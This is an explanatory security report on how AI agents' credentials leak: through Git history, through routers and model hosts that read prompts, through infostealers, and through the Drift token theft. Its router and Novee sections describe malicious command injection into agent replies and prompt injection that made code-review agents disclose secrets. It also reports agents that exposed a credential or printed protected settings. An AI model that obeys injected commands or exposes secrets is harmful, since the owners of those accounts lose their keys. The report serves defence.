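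If a developer deletes the file because it contains a password, the password stays in the repository's history, because Git keeps every committed version. Anyone who can read the repository can still look it up. Apiiro found 734 secrets that appeared only in older versions, spread over 509 repositories. In most cases somebody had deleted the file, so the owners may well believe they have fixed the problem.

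An owner can rewrite the history to remove the file, but forks keep the old version, as they did with the leaking skills. Apiiro found 211 forks, made from 74 repositories, that held the same secrets as the originals. A GitHub search can't find the copies on people's own computers.

Apiiro therefore advises owners to rotate every credential the file has ever held and to clean up afterwards. Changing a database password also disables the old one, but owners usually have to revoke an old API key separately.

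Finding every credential means reading the old versions too. The Japanese edition of GitLab's guide suggests looking for every project that has ever contained the file, including those where someone deleted it or where it exists only on a side branch. It also explains how to set GitLab's scanner to check a project's full history each week. That scanner recognises the same token formats as GitLab's upload check, so a person still has to read the saved commands to find ordinary passwords.

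The file is a risk even if nobody has published it, because malware that collects credentials can read it on the developer's machine. If git is already tracking the file, adding its name to `.gitignore` has no effect until the developer runs `git rm --cached` on it, which stops the tracking without deleting the file from the disk. The developer can then delete the rules that contain secrets and put the credentials in environment variables, so that a future rule records only a variable's name.

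Apiiro also recommends approving patterns rather than exact commands. This keeps passwords out of the file, but it also permits commands the user hasn't reviewed. For example, a rule that allows anything beginning with `curl` lets the agent send any data to any address without asking.

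## Keys read in transit by routers and model hosts

A company can keep Claude Code's settings file off GitHub and still expose the keys in an agent's context, because the harness sends the context to a model host at almost every step. A request may pass through several companies on the way, and each one can read all of it.

### The route from agent to model host

A router is a service that receives requests for many models and forwards each to a model host. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for using one: developers can manage keys in one place, switch between models, cut costs, fall back on another model when one fails, and write code for a single address instead of each host's interface.

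Suppose the small company's agent uses OpenRouter, one of the largest routers, to reach a model that several hosts offer.

1. The harness opens an encrypted connection to OpenRouter and sends the context through it.
2. OpenRouter decrypts the request, reads which model the agent wants and picks a host.
3. OpenRouter opens another encrypted connection, to the host, and sends the context on.
4. The host decrypts the request and runs the model, which can't work on encrypted text.
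5. The reply returns along the same path, and OpenRouter can read that too.

The encryption stops someone who taps the network between two of these machines from reading the traffic, but the router and the host can each read it because each is the intended recipient of a connection. If the context contains the process listing with the Azure key, both companies receive the key in plain text. Some hosts also pass requests on to another company instead of running the model themselves, and the reply looks ordinary to the customer either way.

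Security Arsenal, a security vendor, reports that a researcher set up an online decoy model host that accepted requests in OpenAI's format. Strangers soon found it, relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of "free" model services. A real coding agent then sent it a request with the conversation history, a listing of the developer's files, the folder paths and a list of every tool the agent could run. The researcher did nothing with the request, but a malicious operator could have read it all and replied with commands for the agent to carry out.

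### Canary credentials

A customer can't tell from a reply whether a router or host has kept a copy of the request. Researchers therefore plant canary credentials, which are fake or powerless and which nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If someone uses one, it must have been read where it was planted.

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr describes planting credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud, on decoy servers. The credentials belonged to an account role whose policy denies every action, so the thieves gained nothing by using them. Amazon's refusals identified the role and the attempted action, which showed hrbrmstr what the thieves were after. Over six days, six rented servers took 53 of these credentials and tried to use them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, within ten seconds of each theft.

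If someone uses a canary key left on a server, the researcher learns only that it was taken from there. If every prompt contains a different canary, its use also identifies the prompt, when the researcher sent it and the route it took.

### Malicious routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) used canaries to test 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) attributes the study to the University of California, Santa Barbara.

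Seventeen of the routers touched the AWS canaries in the test requests. All 17 were free, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. That is about 4% of the free routers. One router also drained the ether from a cryptocurrency wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed on purpose. An owner can't revoke a stolen wallet key, as they could an API key, so they have to move the money before the thief does.

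None of the 28 paid routers touched the AWS canaries, but this is weak evidence that paid routers are safe. If one in ten paid routers stole credentials, a random sample of 28 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The sample also wasn't random, and it provides little evidence about large commercial routers such as OpenRouter.

Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the replies. This also endangers credentials, because the harness runs commands that come back in a reply. A router could, for example, replace the name of a package the agent is about to install with the name of a malicious one. That package could then read every key on the machine, including keys that never entered the context. Two routers tried to evade detection by misbehaving only under certain conditions. A test can miss such a router, so the true number may be higher than nine.

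An honest router can also expose its customers if it gets its access to models from a less careful supplier. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaking an OpenAI key and setting up deliberately weak relays, and other people soon began using both. They used the key to generate 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and run more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The weak relays processed two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was already in "YOLO" mode, where it runs commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have made it run any command.

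The 99 credentials found in the 440 sessions show that working sessions on strangers' machines contain many credentials. Chen and colleagues' sandbox couldn't establish this because it used mock credentials. We can't tell from this count how many sessions leaked something, since one session can contain many keys.

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that a customer can install: a gate that blocks whatever its policy doesn't allow, a screen for unusual replies, and an append-only log. The screen can't detect a router that only copies keys, because its replies are normal. The log doesn't prevent the copying either, but the owner can use it to identify which keys to revoke.

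*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read. The customer's software would check cryptographic proof of which program is running there. In the paper's own tests, this design blocked all four of the malicious-router attacks tested. It protects keys only at the router, because the model host still has to read the text. A company can also run its own router, but then it has to secure that software itself, and attackers have compromised LiteLLM, a widely used router program.

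### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a model host promises not to store prompts and replies after it has processed a request. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the promise also means that OpenAI's staff can't review the content and OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they agree.

OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* describes a setting that customers can turn on for all requests, a group of models or a single request. OpenRouter then sends those requests only to endpoints with a zero-retention policy. An endpoint is the entry point that a host behind the router offers for a particular model.

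The setting therefore selects hosts by what they have promised, and it gives OpenRouter no control over what happens on their machines. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, notes that OpenRouter's privacy policy disclaims responsibility for how these hosts handle data. OpenRouter also tells its customers that the setting doesn't cover plugins and tools such as web search. If an agent searches the web for an error message that includes a key, the search service receives the key regardless of what the host has promised.

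Data retention terms can depend on the model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention for business customers who want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, so it could keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models.

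Even a host that keeps its promise has the plain text in memory while it processes the request. An intruder on the server at that moment can copy it.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to AI services to see where the text went. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts and zero-retention settings that had no effect. Moore created the security testing tool Metasploit and is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security firm.

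Every prompt contained a unique web address and a set of canary credentials, which Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes as a fake login and a real AWS key for an empty account. Moore used each secret in only one request to one provider, so any later use would show which request had leaked.

The team also tried to identify the companies that handled the requests. A failed request can return one company's error message wrapped inside another's, which reveals part of the chain. When a prompt contains an image URL, the machine that fetches the image reveals its IP address. The team mapped roughly 2,000 routes this way, and hundreds of them included a system it could not identify. A customer may therefore be unable to identify everyone who receives a prompt, even with considerable effort.

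### Compromised hosts and stolen AWS keys

Outsiders used secrets that the team had included in prompts to the hosts, a sign that at least three hosts had been broken into. In the worst case, thieves took around 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours of the request, and Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that they later made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services.

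According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the thieves checked whether the keys opened S3, where AWS customers store files, or Secrets Manager and Systems Manager Parameter Store, where customers keep passwords and other keys. They also tried to activate AI models in Bedrock, which would have let them run up charges on the owner's account.

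The thieves also tried to add their own users to the account. If they succeed with a real key, revoking that key won't shut them out, because the new user has separate credentials. An owner who learns of such a leak has to revoke the key and then check the account for anything the thief added.

Moore found that some of the stolen prompts came from requests the host had rejected before its model started, so the thieves can't have taken them from the model's output or from a record of completed work. Moore concludes that the thieves copied the data where requests enter the host's systems. Real customers' requests came in at the same point, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves copied those too.

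None of the three hosts knew of the problem until Dragos told them, according to Under30CEO. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the earliest break-in began in mid-July. Some of the break-ins had therefore probably gone unnoticed for months.

### Resellers that logged prompts

Dragos also found prompt theft by resellers of model access. Some marketplaces let resellers compete, often on price, to supply access to the same model. Several resellers on one marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts with its standard logging functions, without exploiting a flaw or getting around any controls.

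Moore identified the resellers by sending the same request for the same model through different resellers, with different credentials each time, and watching which credentials somebody used. If people use only the credentials that went through one reseller, the leak is at that reseller or at a company behind it. Moore concluded that certain resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who later tried the credentials.

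A cheap reseller is a risk even if its security is excellent. Cybernews points out that prompts and replies are often worth more than the computing time used to process them, because they contain source code, business plans and credentials. A reseller can therefore sell access to the model at a discount and make up the difference by profiting from the data.

### Privacy settings that had no effect

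Some companies also appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings or their own policies. Dragos sent prompts to US-based providers and saw the prompts reach AI companies in China. Someone opened one planted address months after the only request containing it, and another appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

Most of the evidence concerns one Chinese laboratory. UA.News reports that more than half of the requests Moore sent to the laboratory's models between July and October led its systems to visit the planted addresses. The share was about two thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the settings gave no visible protection. Requests sent through American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names the laboratory as MiniMax and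 lists AtlasCloud, Novita, StreamLake and OpenRouter as the intermediaries.

These visits are weaker evidence than the use of an AWS key. A program can open every address in a prompt while it processes the request, perhaps to check for dangerous links, and then delete everything. That would be careless with a private address, but it would not break a promise to store nothing. A visit months later is stronger evidence, because somebody must have kept the address.

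Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The router may follow the customer's setting and choose a host that promises zero retention. If that host forwards the request to another company, the promise helps only if that company has also promised zero retention.

### Why the canaries give no rate for the market

The ratio of 200 stolen keys to two million prompts, one in 10,000, is not a meaningful leak rate, because those keys came from a single host during about two weeks. If Moore had sent that host ten times as many prompts, the thieves might have taken 2,000 keys, and if he had left it out, they would have taken none of these. He also didn't spread his prompts over hosts in the same proportions as ordinary customers' traffic, so no rate calculated from them would describe the market.

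An unused canary doesn't prove that a prompt stayed private. A thief may copy a prompt for its source code and ignore the credentials, or save them for later. Some thieves may recognise an empty AWS account as a trap. If an intruder copied 10,000 prompts and tried the keys from 200 of them, the canaries would reveal the theft of only those 200, or 2%.

The figure for the Chinese laboratory is the closest to a real rate because it covers many requests to one company over four months and the visits were frequent. But it applies only to visits involving that laboratory's models.

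Dragos sells security products and investigated its own planted data, so outside confirmation would be valuable. OpenRouter acted on the findings and several hosts then disclosed their own incidents, which provides some confirmation.

### What OpenRouter and the hosts disclosed

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three hosts. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter said in the announcement that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself and that it had notified customers who may be affected. The company is adapting Dragos's method for regular tests, and an endpoint must pass validation to regain zero-retention status.

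ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name the hosts that OpenRouter removed as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Both rely on an article by BleepingComputer, so they don't confirm each other. But Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the removed hosts, and that Dragos's report doesn't connect the three companies' disclosures with the removals. The identification may be right, but *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* says that OpenRouter still hadn't named the hosts on 1 December.

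The three companies did each report an incident. ENTER.CO summarises their explanations:

| Host | What the company reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A third party downloaded samples of stored prompts for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that processed OpenRouter customers' requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
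| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |

Together AI traced its incident to an AI coding agent that had exposed a credential for a GitHub repository. The third party could use that credential to access stored customer prompts, and any keys in those prompts exposed whatever they gave access to. A customer could have lost a key this way even if it had handled its own GitHub accounts perfectly.

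Zero data retention would have helped only in the Together AI case, where the third party would have had no stored prompts to download. At Phala, the attacker was on a server that was processing requests, where the text has to be readable even if nobody stores it. At Novita, the requests reached a company that the customer hadn't chosen and that Novita's retention policy didn't bind.

The hosts that made disclosures may not be the three where Dragos saw signs of a break-in, since Novita describes a routing error that lasted more than five months and mentions no intruder. A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter after an incident involving a third party and is completing security tests. All four say they are strengthening their controls, and they advise customers to rotate any secret that may have been in an affected prompt.

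A customer may find that advice hard to follow. To know which keys to replace, the small company needs a record of which hosts received its agent's requests and what context each request contained. Without that record, it would have to replace all twenty credentials.

### Choosing and testing a route

Moore considers it safest for a company to run the model on its own machines, so that no outsider receives the prompts, but this is expensive. Otherwise he recommends going directly to a major provider. The provider can still read everything, but this removes the router and any resellers, so the customer has only one company's contract and security to examine.

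A company that keeps using a router can specify which hosts it accepts instead of using the default pool, and it can avoid marketplaces with steep discounts. Network Security Magazine also advises customers to check whether a privacy setting changes where their requests go.

Companies can run a small version of Moore's experiment. Thinkst offers free canary credentials, which trigger an alarm when used, and a developer can put one in the agent's context. If the developer uses a different canary for each router or host, the alarm also shows which route to investigate. The agent may set off a false alarm by trying the canary itself, so the developer should first rule that out. If the agent didn't use it, somebody outside has read the context, and the company should revoke every real credential that appeared there.

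## Keys stolen from the agent's machine

A company that runs its own model sends no prompts to outsiders, but it still keeps the agent's files on its computers. Thieves often steal such files with an infostealer, malware that finds passwords, browser data and other valuable files on an infected computer and sends copies to its operator.

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks infostealer infections, reported that an infostealer had copied the files of an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and carries out commands on the machine.

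### What the OpenClaw thief took

| File | What it held | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` | The owner's email address, the location of the agent's working folder and a gateway token | Connect to the agent remotely if its network port is open, or pose as the owner's own software in requests to the gateway |
| `device.json` | The device's public and private keys | Sign messages as the owner's device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or linked cloud services |
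| `soul.md` | Instructions on how the agent should behave | Learn what the agent does without asking |
| `AGENTS.md`, `MEMORY.md` | Notes that the agent keeps between sessions | Learn about the owner's life and work |

OpenClaw's gateway, which accepts connections, uses a bearer token. The private key in `device.json` signs requests, which is safer than sending a token only as long as nobody copies the key.

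Hudson Rock published pictures of the stolen files, so the theft is well documented, but it doesn't report that anyone used the files. Several of its claims are inferences. It says the memory files "likely contain" private messages and calendar entries because `soul.md` included an instruction to be bold about reading and organising things. It says the private key could "potentially" get a thief past OpenClaw's device checks. Hudson Rock's own AI system generated the warning that the files could lead to a total compromise of the owner's digital identity.

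Hudson Rock doesn't mention any API keys for model providers in its description of the files. Netwrix found that OpenClaw keeps such keys in a separate file, `auth-profiles.json`, in plain text by default. If the malware copied the whole OpenClaw folder, the thief probably has them too.

The malware had no component made for OpenClaw. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack*, the researchers think it was a variant of Vidar, a common infostealer, and that it picked up the files because they contained terms like "token" and "private key". Hudson Rock's own account differs slightly in saying that the malware also looked for particular folder names, such as `.openclaw`, which would mean somebody had already added OpenClaw to its list of folders.

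### Malware that looks for agents

Hudson Rock predicted that infostealer developers would soon write modules for agents' files, and several did within months. Vincent and Rousseau (2026), in *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, describe a campaign that used fake download pages for Claude Code and other developer tools. They call its malware the first built specifically to steal API keys from coding assistants such as Cline and Continue. *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (Expert Insights, August 2026) describes Kynx, an infostealer sold by subscription with a module that targets eight developer tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. BlackFog (2026) found another infostealer on sale, Bee Stealer, which takes logins and chat histories from Codex and Claude. It also uses a neural network to read much of the stolen data and write a profile of the victim, so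 the operator can see which accounts are likely to be valuable.

Infostealer operators can start targeting an agent's files with very little work. Rubín explains in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that many infostealers fetch their list of files to steal from the operator's server. When the operator adds a folder to the list, computers that are already infected start sending its contents. Rubín's employer, the security company Gen, detected Amatera and Remus, two infostealers that target agents' files, among tens of thousands of its Windows users over three months. The figure counts detections rather than successful thefts, and may include some users twice.

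In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported on new versions of an infostealer it calls Aoki. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, lists what the newest version takes:

- Claude Code's `.claude.json` file
- cookies from the Claude desktop app and ChatGPT
- Codex's configuration and .env files
- tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro
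- credentials for Amazon's cloud

Earlier versions took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers but ignored AI tools, so somebody added these targets on purpose. Symantec doesn't know who is behind Aoki. 一色 points out in *AIコーディングのAPIキーが狙われている* that Symantec also gives no number of victims and doesn't show what anyone did with the stolen AI credentials. Symantec's report describes malware that reads saved files and doesn't identify a flaw in the AI tools.

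Eight days later, the security company Check Point described an infostealer called Aokigahara, with a module named "aisessions". This is probably the malware Symantec calls Aoki, since Symantec took that name from the string "Aokigahara" in the malware's code. According to Clubic's *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude*, Check Point couldn't confirm that anyone had resold or reused the stolen credentials.

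The evidence of misuse is better for infostealers in general. In 27 confirmed infections that the security company Elastic studied on its customers' computers, thieves logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026). If those cases are typical, an owner who notices an infection a few hours later is usually too late to prevent the first login. For AI accounts, Security Arsenal's *Infostealers Targeting Claude Accounts* (2026) relays reports that someone used stolen sessions to enter an unknown number of people's Claude accounts.

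### Why a stolen session gets past the password

Many of the stolen files contain session tokens rather than API keys. A session token is the credential that keeps someone logged in to a service.

1. The user enters a password.
2. The service asks for a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone.
3. The service creates a session token, and the browser saves it, usually in a small file called a cookie.
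4. The browser sends the token with every later request, and the service checks only the token.

If a thief loads the token into another browser, the service treats the thief's requests as part of a session that has already passed both checks. Changing the password may not lock the thief out unless the service also ends existing sessions.

Okta, a company that sells login systems, looked for such tokens in a collection of stolen data that someone gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta counted the distinct tokens for each provider and checked how many had not yet reached their expiry date.

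| Provider | Distinct session tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 (50%) | 26 |

Okta says most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting every Google token. Google uses one login for all its services, so a token from someone who only reads Gmail counts. Anthropic's tokens are a better guide to AI accounts, and they appeared on about 7% of the machines. Okta didn't report logging in with any of the tokens, and a service can end a session before its token expires. But sellers give away such collections to attract paying customers, so the data they sell may contain more tokens that still work.

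Okta also found 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. The rate would probably be much higher on computers that run agents, because infostealers infect the computers of all kinds of people. Okta's example is someone who downloaded a pirated copy of a strategy game.

A thief can easily profit from a stolen AI key or session by using the model at the owner's expense or selling that access. Gizmodo describes Telegram shops that offer stolen Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini logins with bulk discounts and a money-back guarantee. Okta cites an AI testing company that lost $600,000 in AI credits to a stolen API key. A spending cap on the key would limit such a loss but wouldn't protect the conversations in a stolen account.

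The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) mentions two measures that make a copied token harder to use. If a company accepts requests only from its own internet addresses, the token fails when a thief tries it from anywhere else. Device-bound session credentials, a newer method that Chrome supports, require the browser to prove that it holds a cryptographic key stored on the original device. Websites have to add support for this method, and Okta says adoption is still at an early stage. Neither measure stops malware that sends its requests from the infected computer.

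### Where agents keep their credentials

Kramer, who works at the security firm SpecterOps, sorts the files that four coding agents leave on a machine by what they reveal. Login files contain access and refresh tokens. Settings files show which outside services the agent can reach and which commands it may run without approval. Session transcripts reveal internal addresses and any credentials they contain, and session lists show which projects are active. Kramer considers transcripts the most useful files to an intruder after the login files.

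macOS, Windows and many Linux systems provide an encrypted store for passwords and tokens, called Keychain on macOS and Credential Manager on Windows. This table shows how some of the tools Netwrix reviewed use these stores.

| Tool | Where it keeps credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain on macOS; a plain text file on Linux and Windows |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | System keychain; a plain text file on Linux machines without one |
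| ChatGPT desktop app | Mainly the system keychain |
| Cline | Model keys in the code editor's encrypted store; credentials for MCP servers in plain text |
| Continue | Plain text by default |
| OpenClaw | Plain text by default |

A tool that uses the keychain for its own login may still keep other services' credentials in plain text. On a Mac, Claude Code puts its login in Keychain, but the tokens for its MCP servers may be in `.claude.json`, one of the files that Aoki takes. If the small company's agent reached GitHub, the team chat and the customer database through MCP servers, a thief could get the credentials for all three without getting the Claude login. The file of saved "don't ask again" approvals is in plain text too.

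### Why permissions and keychains give limited help

On a typical computer, every program runs under a user's account and can read most of the files that user can. File permissions keep out other users, but not an infostealer that the owner started by mistake, because it runs under the owner's account. In 12 of Elastic's 27 cases, the infection came through a fake verification page that persuaded the user to copy and run a command.

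Netwrix also found a gap in file permissions when developers run Linux inside Windows. By default, the Linux side can treat Windows files as readable by everyone, so any program there may be able to read a Claude login file that Windows protects from other users.

Encryption gives limited protection if any of the user's programs can get the decryption key. Cline and some other tools keep secrets in the code editor VS Code's encrypted database, and the system keychain holds the key to it. Netwrix says that any program running as the user can fetch that key. The encryption protects the database if someone steals the disk, but malware on a running computer can get around it. Rubín makes the same point about agents' files in general.

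System keychains still make theft harder. The February malware copied files, so if OpenClaw had kept its gateway token in a keychain, the stolen copy of `openclaw.json` would not have contained a readable token. But malware can also target the keychain. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes a program, linked to North Korea, built to copy the whole macOS login keychain. The copy is encrypted, so the thief normally needs the user's password as well. One way to get it is a fake macOS password prompt, which the malicious trading skill on SkillsMP used.

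The agent can also bypass its own protection, because it too runs as the user. Netwrix notes that OpenClaw hides credentials when the agent requests its settings, but an agent with access to files can print the settings file, which puts the credentials in the session transcript. An intruder can also use an AI application to reach credentials. In one of Elastic's cases, commands run through the ChatGPT desktop app read an internal document and then opened the user's saved passwords. The intruder already had access to the Mac, and Elastic doesn't claim that the app had a flaw.

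Keeping the real keys off the agent's machine avoids most of these problems, but the place that stores them becomes a target. In the same week as the Aoki report, the company behind the coding agent OpenCode disclosed a break-in at its online service, which stores customers' API keys and forwards their requests. 一色 reports that the break-in may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of the service's users. Some users reported unrecognised charges of hundreds of dollars, but nobody has confirmed that the break-in caused them.

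### What shorter retention changes

Deleting transcripts sooner leaves less for malware to copy. Suppose an agent prints a database password once a year, and an infostealer copies the disk once, on a random day. If the harness deletes transcripts after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default, the copy has about an 8% chance of containing the password. With a seven-day limit, the chance is about 2%. If the user never deletes transcripts, any copy made after the agent first prints the password will contain it.

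The benefit is much smaller if the agent prints the same secret often. The assistant in NordLayer's case read its configuration file in ten sessions over three weeks, or about once every two days. A thief needs only one copy, and a seven-day limit would typically have left three or four on the disk.

Keeping transcripts for less time doesn't protect login files and MCP settings, which have to stay on the machine for the agent to work. It also gives little protection against malware that stays on the computer and copies each new transcript. If a leak occurs, the deleted transcripts may have been the owner's only record of which keys the agent printed. A company could keep a separate list of the names of the credentials each session used, and then delete the transcripts early.

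### Detecting and cleaning up a theft

Detecting that a program has read a file is harder than detecting that it has changed one. Kramer points out that ordinary file monitoring on macOS and Windows records changes, and an infostealer can steal keys without changing any files. Windows can record reads of chosen files, but an administrator has to turn this on for each location. Model providers offer business customers activity logs, which may show someone using a stolen account from elsewhere.

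Rubín recommends that victims do the following from a different, clean device:

- end all sessions with AI services
- replace API keys and any credentials in MCP settings
- review connected applications and recent account activity
- check what the saved conversations contained

Replacing the credentials from a clean device matters because malware on the infected one could steal the new credentials as soon as the owner enters them. Saved conversations need a separate check because they may contain passwords for systems the agent never connected to, such as a password the user pasted in while asking for help with an error.

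### Secrets from code-review agents

An outsider can sometimes get credentials from an agent's machine without installing malware on it. In July 2026, the security company Novee reported that prompt injection could make automated code-review agents disclose secrets. These agents run on build machines, often without a person checking each step, and read text that strangers submit. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes tests by Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, on repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

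| Product | What Novee reported | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | The agent disclosed secrets in its default configuration | Several rounds of fixes, with a bounty for Meged's findings |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | The software didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set | A security advisory rated 10.0, the highest possible severity, and an "Update to the Trust Model" |
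| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Later stages of a job trusted data that an earlier stage had written | No specific fix reported |

The article reports that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets but doesn't specify whether Google's or OpenAI's did, so the evidence of leaked credentials is stronger for Anthropic than for the other two. Meged says each of Anthropic's fixes closed the vulnerability he had reported, but that he still recovered secrets in the final round. He attributes the problem to the harness rather than the model. A harness may approve an action as safe and then use the result somewhere that makes it unsafe.

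Meged advises teams to trace where an agent's output goes after the harness approves an action, especially if another program with broader rights uses that output or the public can read it. He says most teams check only what the agent itself is allowed to do.

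## Salesloft Drift: tokens from one chat agent opened hundreds of companies

The company that supplies an agent may also hold credentials for its customers' accounts, so one break-in can expose all of those customers. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, where businesses keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. The thieves then searched the copied text for more credentials.

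### Why Drift held its customers' tokens

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads in Salesforce (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft, which makes sales software, bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record.

A chatbot that records leads at any hour can't ask an employee to log in each time, so an administrator connects it once. According to the *Trust Center*, where Clari/Salesloft posts its security notices, the administrator clicks "Connect Account" in Drift, logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. Drift then holds an access token and a refresh token for that Salesforce account.

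Many customers connected other services too. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services whose tokens the thieves took. Some customers had used API keys instead of OAuth for these connections, which made the clean-up harder.

### From a GitHub account to the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate. Mandiant found that the thieves used Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs that run on GitHub. In its final summary, Mandiant added that the thieves used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied secrets stored in environment variables.

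The thieves then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' accounts. Clari/Salesloft's published summaries don't explain how the thieves got from GitHub to AWS. One of the stolen environment variables may have held an AWS credential, but that is a guess. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account either, and the final summary still doesn't explain it.

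| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins, according to Mandiant's final summary |
| 8–18 August | The thieves copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in Drift may be compromised |
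| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline; Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion ends |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Mandiant's end date is 16 days after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens. Salesloft had said in an August notice that it saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity. The final summary doesn't specify what the thieves did in those 16 days, so the later date may only mean that they could still reach part of Drift until it went offline.

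### How the thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases

Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects websites and speeds them up, used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact it. It also handled customer support in Salesforce. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of what the thieves did in its account, with times in UTC:

1. On 12 August at 22:14, they logged in with the stolen Drift credential and listed the kinds of record the account held.
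2. On 13 August, they looked up the structure of the support cases and ran a broad query that returned some of the data.
3. On 14 August, they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handled cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow.
4. On 16 August, they counted the cases.
5. On 17 August at 11:11, they logged in from a new address and started a bulk export. It finished in three minutes and 22 seconds.
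6. Twenty-four seconds later, they tried to delete the record of the export job.

Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The thieves had copied the subject lines and text of support cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments.

The attackers had finished copying data three days before Salesloft revoked the tokens. Revocation could still prevent further access, but it had no effect on the data they already had.

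### Keys inside the support cases

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work on threat intelligence at Google, conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. They report that the thieves searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores business data. One of the sample queries that Clari/Salesloft published filters cases by a text pattern, which Salesloft describes as a search for known kinds of secret. The thieves may therefore have begun looking for secrets before they exported anything.

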